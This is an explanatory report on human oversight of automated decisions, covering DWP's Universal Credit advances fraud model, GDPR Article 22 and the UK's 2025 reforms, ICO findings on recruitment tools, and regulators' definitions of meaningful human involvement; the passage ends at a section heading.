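# Human oversight of automated decisions: what the rules leave open and how organisations fill the gaps

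## The human role in an automated decision, and what a rule can leave unsaid

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person take part in, monitor or review decisions that software makes, or helps to make, about people. Public authorities and companies use such software to pay benefits, screen job applicants and approve loans. Many laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, or require a person to supervise them, in the hope that someone will catch errors and answer for the result. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in these processes, reports that over forty government policies in the United States require some kind of human involvement. Most of the difficulty comes from what such requirements leave unspecified.

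An automated decision system is software that produces a decision about a person, or a score, ranking or recommendation that someone bases a decision on. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it. Human involvement is meaningful when the person can and does influence the outcome, so a token approval does not count.

### One claim, from data to outcome

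People who apply for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates fraud and error in them at between zero and £60 million. It scores requests with a machine learning model, which it describes in a public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

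The model learns from the outcomes of past requests and uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff, according to *Good decision-making* in the barristers' magazine Counsel. A DWP employee looks at all available and relevant information and approves or declines the request before any payment is due. Requests go through automatically if no fraud control flags them. A claimant who is refused can ask again or appeal in the ordinary way, and the refusal does not by itself mean that the underlying claim for Universal Credit fails.

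A system's provider is the organisation that develops it or places it on the market, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on people (in data protection law, usually the "controller"). DWP is both, since no third party was involved in developing the model. The reviewer is the person who examines an individual output before or after it takes effect, in this case the employee who opens the file. The affected person is the claimant. An overseer monitors a system and can step in, but need not see every case. The Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the DWP team that owns the model, is the closest to an overseer here.

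Unusually, DWP mixes the high-risk files with a control group of randomly chosen ones, gives the reviewer no risk rating, and does not reveal that a model sent the file. This is fairer to the claimant, and it also affects how the model is measured, because DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer declines the request. If reviewers could see which files the model had flagged and simply declined them, the model would look close to perfect. Because they cannot, DWP's finding that the model is around three times as effective as random selection is more credible.

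In its fairness assessment from the same exercise, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP reported that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it, noting that "a human always reviews the evidence and makes a decision" and that the median delay for a legitimate claimant was one day.

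Outsiders can check only part of this. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, but *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts it at around one million people in a year. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up the concerns about nationality and closed the matter in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, based on data it could not publish. That assurance covers the model and its safeguards. The public has almost no information about how long reviewers spend on a file or how freely they decide.

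### Three positions for the human

The reviewer of a flagged advance approves each case, and no decision is made without them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this role to a gate. A person who monitors many cases is more like a switch, because the system makes decisions by default and the person can stop or change them. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, but they differ if the person falls asleep. A system that acts only after approval stops, while one that gives the person thirty seconds to veto lets every decision through.

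What monitoring can correct also depends on its timing. Someone watching live can correct the current case, but reviewing last week's logs can only improve later decisions, unless the organisation delays its decisions until the check is complete.

The remaining position is review on request, where a person looks at a decision that already stands because the affected individual objects. UK law uses a different term for this than for the other two. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that human *involvement* happens while the decision is being made and helps determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply, whereas human *intervention* is a safeguard that follows a solely automated decision.

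One system can contain all three. DWP's reviewers act as a gate, but only for advance requests that are flagged. Its yearly fairness analysis is a form of monitoring after the fact, and its appeals are review on request.

A person's position in the process is a poor guide to how much they contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. It treats the human as an "oracle" that the machine consults, and considers whether the answer can alter the output. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it. In an *endpoint action*, the person makes one real choice at the end, and their answer becomes the output. In an *involved interaction*, the person and the machine pass the problem back and forth. With a route planner, this is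 the difference between accepting or rejecting a single route, choosing among several, and working out the journey together. DWP's reviewer, who receives a file and no recommendation, performs an endpoint action. A clerk who must click "accept" on a finished recommendation is also a gate, but performs trivial monitoring.

### What a complete rule would settle

A rule that requires a human should first state what the human is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the affected person, bearing accountability and slowing the process down. These roles need different arrangements, since a person needs time and evidence to catch errors but not to take the blame.

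The next questions are practical. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, issued a self-assessment list that covers most of these questions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The table compares the checklist's suggestions with what DWP has published about the advances model.

| Question | EDPS checklist | DWP's published account |
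| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews? | Staff with defined competences; more than one for high-stakes decisions | "A DWP employee" |
| At what point? | No fixed point | Before payment |
| With what information? | Plain-language reasons and a confidence score | All available and relevant information, but no risk rating |
| With what training? | Mandatory, including known failures of the system | "N/A" |
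| With how much time? | Realistic timeframes and a maximum workload per shift | No figure |
| With what power? | Explicit authority to override, and to halt the whole system | Approve or decline the request |
| At what personal cost? | No reprisal for halting the system | No information |
| With what record? | A log and analysis of every override | Comparison of outcomes with a control group |

An override is a reviewer's departure from the system's output. The "N/A" under training may be reasonable, since the reviewers never handle the model itself. On information, the EDPS would show the reviewer a confidence score to help them judge how far to rely on the output, while DWP hides the score so that the reviewer cannot rely on it. Both choices are defensible, and the wording of the UK statute does not settle which to use. A regulatory gap is a question like this one, which statute, guidance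 and case law leave open for the deployer to answer.

### Which texts bind

The UK provision on law-enforcement processing, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which Parliament rewrote in 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provision lists no other factors and does not mention the reviewer's training, time or authority.

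Court judgments are also binding, because they settle what a statute means for later cases. But courts answer only the questions that litigants bring, on the facts of one dispute, often years after the system came into use.

Regulators' guidance is far more detailed than the law but has less force. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new draft guidance in March. Its functions passed to the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) distinguishes the law from the regulator's interpretation of it and from recommendations. Ignoring a recommendation does not in itself break the law, though an organisation that does so may find the regulator harder to persuade later. The EDPS checklist has even less force, because the EDPS states that it is not a formal tool for assessing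 compliance.

A statutory code of practice carries more legal weight than guidance but less than statute. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as Parliament first passed it, breaching such a code does not in itself make anyone liable, but a court must take any relevant provision into account. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Commissioner to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the final code to carry the same weight as the existing ones. Until then, a UK deployer deciding how long a review should take has little to rely on that a court must consider.

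### The argument in four premises

If the law asks for a human and leaves the deployer to decide what that human does, one would expect the deployer's own interests to shape the answer. The worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal rules turn on whether a human is involved.
2. They do not specify what that involvement must consist of.
3. Deployers therefore choose its form, under pressure to save time and money.
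4. The cheapest form that appears to comply often makes disagreeing with the machine costlier than agreeing.

So an organisation can appear to comply while little review takes place.

Since February 2026, UK data protection law has given people subject to a significant, solely automated decision rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar line. Adding a reviewer can therefore take rights away from the affected person, which is a fair exchange only if the reviewer actually examines the decision.

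Scholars broadly agree on the second premise. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both EU laws fall short on the qualitative aspects of oversight, and Chiodo and colleagues call how the laws portray the human simplistic.

DWP openly acknowledges the pressure in the third premise. It once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now rejects full checks on everyone as inefficient, which is hard to dispute given its volumes. Each extra minute spent reviewing a file also costs money. Deployers also choose what to call the result. They use "decision support" for a system that they say informs a human decision without making it, and that label can depend on fine distinctions in wording. In October 2026 a minister told MPs, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does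 not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model does refer requests to staff because of fraud risk, so the minister's answer is correct only if a check before payment does not count as an investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that a month later DWP was testing another model, to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions.

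The fourth premise depends partly on psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. People stop looking for contrary information once a computer has supplied an answer, especially when they are short of time or the system seems more expert than they are. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

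Rubber-stamping, the approval of outputs without examining them, is a different failure. A reviewer who knows the machine makes mistakes may still do it because the job leaves no alternative. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they also had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff passed many debt notices without proper review while managers set targets for volume. Training against automation bias would have done little for either group. Reviewers also take a personal risk when they override the machine, because if it turns out to have been right, they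 alone are responsible for the mistake.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many "are likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The finding suggests that this pattern occurs, but the sample is small and the ICO said only "likely", so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

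Any of the four premises can fail, and each is tested below. The first fails where a duty applies whether or not a human took part. The second fails where a statute specifies what the human must be able to do, as the EU's AI Act does for overseers of high-risk systems. The third is weak wherever a wrong decision costs the deployer more than a careful review would. DWP's design counts at least partly against the fourth, because a reviewer who never sees the score has no machine result to go against.

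## "Solely automated": the threshold that decides whether the rules apply

Article 22 of the GDPR is the clearest example of a rule that depends on whether a human is involved. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks this into three conditions that must all hold: an organisation makes a decision, the decision is based only on automation, and the consequences are serious. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

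As an exception, Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

Although the first paragraph of Article 22 describes a right, the EU's data protection authorities read it in 2017 as a prohibition. On that reading, an organisation needs an exception before it automates any significant decision. If Article 22 were only a right, the organisation could automate such decisions until somebody objected.

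The rule is older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 already barred public authorities and private organisations from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, and it restricted court decisions as well. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive made this a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions, and the GDPR kept the right in 2018, with explicit references to profiling. Such a limit is easier to apply to a court than to a company, because a court always has a judge, whereas a bank or a personnel department chooses whether to involve a person and what that person does.

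### Why a nominal reviewer pays

If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation needs one of the exceptions. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic and, in most cases, let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these duties applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, figures from an example in the ICO's *Key findings*. Software scores every applicant, and 9,900 will be rejected. The review times below and the assumption that 5% of rejected applicants would ask for a human review are invented for illustration.

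| What the employer does | Staff time | Article 22 duties, if nobody challenges the classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automates openly and spends 20 minutes on each person who asks for a review | 165 hours | An exception, information for applicants, human intervention on request |
| Reviews every rejection for five minutes | 825 hours | None |
| Has someone click "reject" every five seconds | 14 hours | None |
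| Calls the tool "decision support" and lets it filter as before | No extra time | None |

The rules either apply or they don't, but a person's influence on a decision can range from none to complete. Five minutes of reading therefore has the same legal result as five seconds of clicking, but takes sixty times as long. An organisation that wants to be exempt has a reason to add only as much human involvement as the exemption requires.

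The approaches in the last two rows do not lawfully avoid the rules. The 2017 guidelines already required more than "a token review", so an employer that merely clicks to approve is still making solely automated decisions and owes its applicants everything in the first row. The saving lasts only until someone finds out. Applicants are best placed to object but are unlikely to, because employers must tell them about automated decisions only when those decisions are solely automated. An employer that has classified itself out of scope therefore stops sending the notice that might have led someone to dispute the classification.

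All of this can happen without bad faith. A manager who watches a colleague press a button for every candidate may sincerely believe that the colleague is deciding, and Article 22 contains no test against which to check that belief.

There is a reasonable defence of the threshold, but it assumes that someone can tell genuine review from clicking. The threshold exempts decisions that a person has genuinely reviewed, and its drafters presumably hoped to encourage such review. The rest of data protection law, including the rules on fairness and accuracy, also applies whether or not a human took part. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 narrowed one way to avoid the rules by treating some credit scores as decisions in themselves, but most organisations still make the first assessment of whether the rules apply on their own.

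### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK has made it easier to automate decisions openly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

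An organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or legal authority to let software make a significant decision alone, but it must still provide the safeguards described earlier. The old restrictions now apply only when the decision relies wholly or partly on sensitive information (legally, "special category data").

The 165-hour option is now easier for the employer in the table, because it no longer has to find an exception. This weakens the motive for pretending that a human decides but doesn't remove it, since 165 hours is still far more than 14 and telling applicants that a machine rejected them may invite complaints. Applicants lose some protection, because decisions that used to be unlawful without an exception are now lawful. Where special category data is involved, the employer's motive for pretending is as strong as before.

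The reform also defined "solely" in the statute. Article 22A uses the same words as the law-enforcement provision described earlier: a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Deployers can no longer rely on the literal meaning of "solely" to argue that a single click by a person means a decision is not solely automated. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the regulator's 2026 study of recruitment, presents the definition as confirming its long-standing guidance that human involvement must be active and more than a rubber stamp.

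But Parliament did not define "meaningful", so the dispute is now about what that word means. In the law-enforcement version of the rules, the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The regulations could either accept or exclude a click on a dashboard.

The undefined phrase "meaningful human involvement" matters even more when a police force withholds the safeguards. The same provisions allow this where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but the force must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. If the person affected does not know that the decision was automated, they depend entirely on this reconsideration, and the Act does not specify how good it must be.

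### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU is debating a narrower change, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The proposal would reword Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, and it would loosen the exception for contracts. At present the decision must be "necessary" for the contract, which leaves room to argue that automation is never necessary if a human could make the decision. Under the Commission's text the exception would apply even then, so a lender that employs loan officers could rely on it to approve and refuse loans by software alone.

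The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, "with human intervention reduced to a formal step". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the member states' first compromise draft in the Council because it no longer weakened Article 22.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to the second draft, describes a text that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. The looser reading of "necessary" returns in recital 38 rather than in the article itself. Recitals, which form the preamble of an EU law, guide its interpretation but do not create rules. The Council's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026 contains the same clarification and states that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent a controller from automating it. That statement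 would give a lender's lawyers most of what they need to defend automated decisions, whether it appears in a recital or an article.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor these Council drafts would define "solely" or say what a human must do for a decision to fall outside the term. They would affect the incentive to add a nominal reviewer only indirectly, and in a way that counts against EDRi's objection. If more organisations could lawfully automate decisions openly, fewer would need a nominal reviewer, and more customers would be told about the automation and could ask for a human. EDRi is concerned about how much that human's involvement would be worth, which the drafts do not address either.

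The package is some way from becoming law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reports it expects to settle in February. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording.

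### How employers classify themselves

The best evidence on whether organisations classify themselves out of scope comes from the ICO's recruitment study. *Recruitment rewired*, the study's summary, stresses that the employers, over 30 of them, took part voluntarily. The ICO examined how they organised their hiring and reviewed some of their privacy notices and risk assessments, but it was not conducting an audit or an investigation. It calls the findings a snapshot and names no employer or tool. It did not look at outcomes, so the study cannot show whether any suitable candidate missed out on a job.

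The ICO uses words like "most" and "many" without giving counts, which makes the results hard to generalise. Employers with something to hide had a reason not to volunteer, so those who took part may be more careful than average. This is a guess, and they could instead be less careful than average if the ICO approached the heaviest users of automation first.

Tools that employers regarded as decision support typically gave each candidate a "fit" score, based on a written application or a test, using weights the recruiter had set. Hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and formally made the choice of who would go forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers at all.

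In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that these were solely automated decisions.

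The manager is therefore meaningfully involved in some decisions but not in others made on the same screen the same afternoon. Human attention goes mostly to the candidates who succeed, while nobody reads the applications of those who would most want to contest the result. An inspector who saw only the training material would have found nothing wrong, because it instructed managers to review every candidate.

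The ICO does not classify the amber candidates. Whether a decision about one of them was solely automated presumably depends on whether the manager opened the file. An employer that keeps no record of which files were opened cannot know which rejected candidates were owed the legal safeguards. In the ICO's view, a human has to be involved in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. The criteria for meaningful review determine what the manager would have to do with a red file for the involvement to count.

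An employer also cannot count the people who built the system as human involvement in the decision. The ICO accepts that managers and psychologists help to design the scoring, but their work ends long before any candidate applies, and they cannot change a particular result.

Many job applications open with what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. A "no" ends the application automatically. The ICO does not regard this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate, so these rejections fall outside the law on automated decisions. This makes sense for a legal requirement that the employer cannot waive. It is less convincing for kill questions about qualifications or skills that the employer has chosen to require, which the ICO also describes. Somebody with an equivalent foreign qualification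 may not know whether to answer yes or no, and a human might well have accepted the qualification.

Employers that did not think they were making automated decisions had therefore not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not fully inform candidates. Many of these employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and involving a human, which limited the damage. Rejected candidates could use these procedures, but they would not have known that the decision was automated.

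The ICO has told employers either to involve a human meaningfully in every decision or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. It also asked the tools' developers to review their marketing. In an earlier report on developers, the ICO noted that many providers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but that employers could still use them that way, whatever the provider intended.

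Some employers appear to have gone further. In a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals, cited by the ICO, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey deserves some caution because it comes from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, but its finding is consistent with the ICO's own evidence.

### What the adoption figures count

These findings make official statistics on automated decisions hard to interpret. The ICO's draft impact assessment for its new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The figure was 10% among businesses with 250 or more employees.

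The assessment says many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" because the legal category covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It infers that solely automated decisions are in fact uncommon, since many of these systems keep a human involved to some degree.

The recruitment study gives a reason to doubt that inference. Most employers in it also described their systems as "decision support", and the regulator found that many were probably wrong. If the businesses in the survey make the same mistake, the real share making automated decisions is higher than the reported 1% by an unknown amount. The error may be more common in recruitment, which combines high volumes with strong time pressure, and could be smaller in other fields. But the survey cannot show how often businesses misjudge their systems, because it relies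 on their own assessments.

Automated decisions are either common in UK finance or very rare, depending on whether one counts systems in which a human has some part. The impact assessment reports that 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024 and that 55% of the applications involved automated decision-making, but that only 2% of the automated decision-making uses were fully autonomous. The assessment defines automated decision-making as decisions without meaningful human involvement, yet most of the systems it counts have some such involvement.

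In the same document, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. The 84% could include employers whose managers glance at red candidates.

### Wider thresholds, and who applies them

A legislator could respond by dropping "solely" and regulating any system that matters to the outcome. The UK government does this for its own departments through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires them to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. DWP's record of the advances model is public even though a human reviews every flagged request. By November 2025 the register held more than 100 systems, including tools for child maintenance and tax investigations. However, the standard requires only publication and does not cover private employers and lenders.

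New York City applied a wider threshold to private companies. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, so a tool can be covered even if a human makes the final decision.

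The city's rules then narrowed that phrase. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law does not apply to an employer that treats the output as one of several equally weighted factors. The employer judges how much weight the output has and does not have to tell anyone what it concluded.

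For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study does not interpret this as widespread law-breaking because outsiders cannot tell why an employer has posted nothing, which is the problem its title refers to. The employer may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have judged that its tool does not substantially assist anyone.

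Official enforcement did little to separate them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was applying the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Part of that gap reflects how hard the department looked, which a better-run agency could fix. The rest comes from the law's design, because an agency that finds no audit report still has to establish how the employer weighs the tool's score. If every employer using a scoring tool had to declare it and give its reasons for considering the tool out of scope, the department would at least have a claim to check.

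## What makes human involvement meaningful

The ICO treated the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the hiring manager had glanced at them and taken part in the decision. The manager's involvement would have counted only if it had been "meaningful", a term defined in four official texts from the EU's data protection authorities, the ICO, the Dutch data protection authority and California's privacy regulator. All four expect a reviewer to understand the system's output, look at the case and have the power to change the result. They differ on what the reviewer has to look at, and only California's text is binding law.

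### Four definitions and their legal force

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention meaningful involvement. The idea comes from the guidelines that the EU authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, which the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". A court may read the GDPR differently from the authorities, but organisations under investigation will usually face the authorities' interpretation first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the authorities coordinate, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

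The newest definition is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter. It says an organisation "must" ensure that human involvement is active and comes before the decision takes effect. The reviewer "should" meet five listed criteria, and the organisation "should" keep a record of what the reviewer did. In ICO guidance, "must" conventionally marks a legal requirement, and "should" marks an expectation that an organisation needs a good reason to depart from. The older guidance stays in place until the ICO finalises the new text, which will also inform the statutory code. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November 2026.

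The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consulted on its document in March 2025 and published the final version in July. The draft is mostly a set of questions for people who design a review process, and it states that it is not a checklist. Several respondents asked about its legal status, according to the authority's summary of the replies, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the final version as practical help.

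About two weeks later, the Dutch data protection authority was using the document to supervise the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. A letter of 8 August, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), cites it for the view that time pressure or an unclear system can make a decision count as solely automated even if a person reviewed it. The document is not binding, but ignoring it is risky. The same data protection authority has fined Uber nearly €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

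California's rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three conditions a reviewer must meet for involvement to count. If the reviewer meets all three, the rules do not apply. The state's Office of Administrative Law has approved the regulations, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

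An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also covered output that served as "a key factor" in a human's decision. Under that wording, adding a competent reviewer would not have been enough to avoid the rules. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism.

| | EU guidelines | ICO draft | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | California regulations |
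| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Ability to influence the outcome; discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to overrule the algorithm, and freedom to use it in practice | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Knowledge | Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Skill to make the decision, and a general understanding of the algorithm | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
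| Material | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | The output and any other relevant information |
| Timing | No fixed point | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | Before the final decision, preferably not just as a last check | Not stated |
| Record | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment | How the human was involved | Written policy, impact assessment, monitoring | None in the definition |

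### Hard cases

Suppose the employer in the earlier example has a manager check one in ten of its 9,900 rejections. Nobody looks at the other 8,910. The ICO's draft rules out ad hoc spot checks because they leave decisions unreviewed in this way. Sampling also falls short of the other definitions, because they concern a person's part in a particular decision. It is still useful for checking the reviewers. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, in addition to the reviews.

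If a manager reads only about the high scorers, the manager's involvement is not meaningful for anyone else under any of the four definitions. The manager may be well trained and have full authority, but has not analysed the low scorers' results or considered their data. The Dutch authority would also look at how the screen presents the results. It warns in its draft that a red score can suggest wrongdoing where there is none, and that people give too much weight to whatever they see first. Even an alphabetical list of places can therefore make someone from Amsterdam more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer.

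An employer with 100 jobs to fill could fairly object that reading the weakest thousand applications is a waste of time. None of the definitions makes an exception for this, so in the UK the employer's remaining option is to automate the decisions openly.

Human involvement is also not meaningful if the reviewer sees only a score, though the definitions differ on what else the reviewer needs. The ICO's wording covers the data "on which the decision was based", so an employer could argue that showing the reviewer the system's own inputs is enough. The other three definitions go further. In one example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a fraud system flags an unusually large amount because someone misplaced a comma, which a person would spot by rereading the input. In another, the address field is blank because the person's address is protected. Rereading the input would not explain the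 blank field, and the reviewer may have to contact the person.

DWP's reviewers see the evidence in the file but not the model's score. Under a literal reading of California's test they would fail, because they cannot "review and analyze" an output they never see. The ICO's criterion on understanding the system also fits them badly. Yet they are probably more independent than many reviewers who would pass. The sensible answer is that there is no automated decision to exempt, because the model only selects files and a person then decides without using its output. A cautious lawyer might still advise showing reviewers the score, which would make their judgment less independent.

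The Dutch draft recommends an approach closer to DWP's. It suggests that reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's answer, and that the organisation mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected. Reviewers then cannot assume that every file was selected for a good reason.

In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning letter. The example is convincing if the manager could also decide not to send the letter. But the ICO mentions only a review of the clocking-in data, which the manager could complete by checking the system's count without considering whether the employee deserves a warning.

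The Dutch draft has a similar example, but in it the reviewer contributes a fact that the clock did not record. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who only checked the count would probably not have done enough under the European, Dutch and Californian wording, because the reason for the lateness is clearly relevant. The case is arguable under the ICO's wording, although the regulator calls its criteria non-exhaustive and could ask for more.

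Human involvement is harder to judge when a reviewer has the authority to change decisions but never uses it. California's test requires the reviewer to have authority, and a person can have it for years without changing a decision. The ICO's draft refers to "actual impact on the outcome", but a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct result will leave it unchanged, and that review still seems meaningful. The draft presumably means that the review must be able to change the outcome.

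The Dutch authority pays more attention to what stops people from using their power to override a system. In one of its examples, a manager gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been shown how to make changes in the system. In another, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The manager and the claims reviewers could all have full authority in their job descriptions, but if they never override the system, an outsider could not tell them apart from reviewers whose system is always right.

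None of the definitions counts a system's designer as a reviewer if the designer sees no individual cases, and the ICO also excludes someone who only enters the data. The ICO considers that a fixed rule, like the kill questions in job applications, needs no reviewer. But a lettings platform's software is making a decision when it weighs a person's letting history, ratings from landlords and payment behaviour.

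This gives deployers a reason to describe their systems as simple rules. "Reject everyone who scores below 60" should not count as one, even though it sounds like one and a human chose the number, because the score is itself an evaluation of the person.

### What the deployer still has to decide

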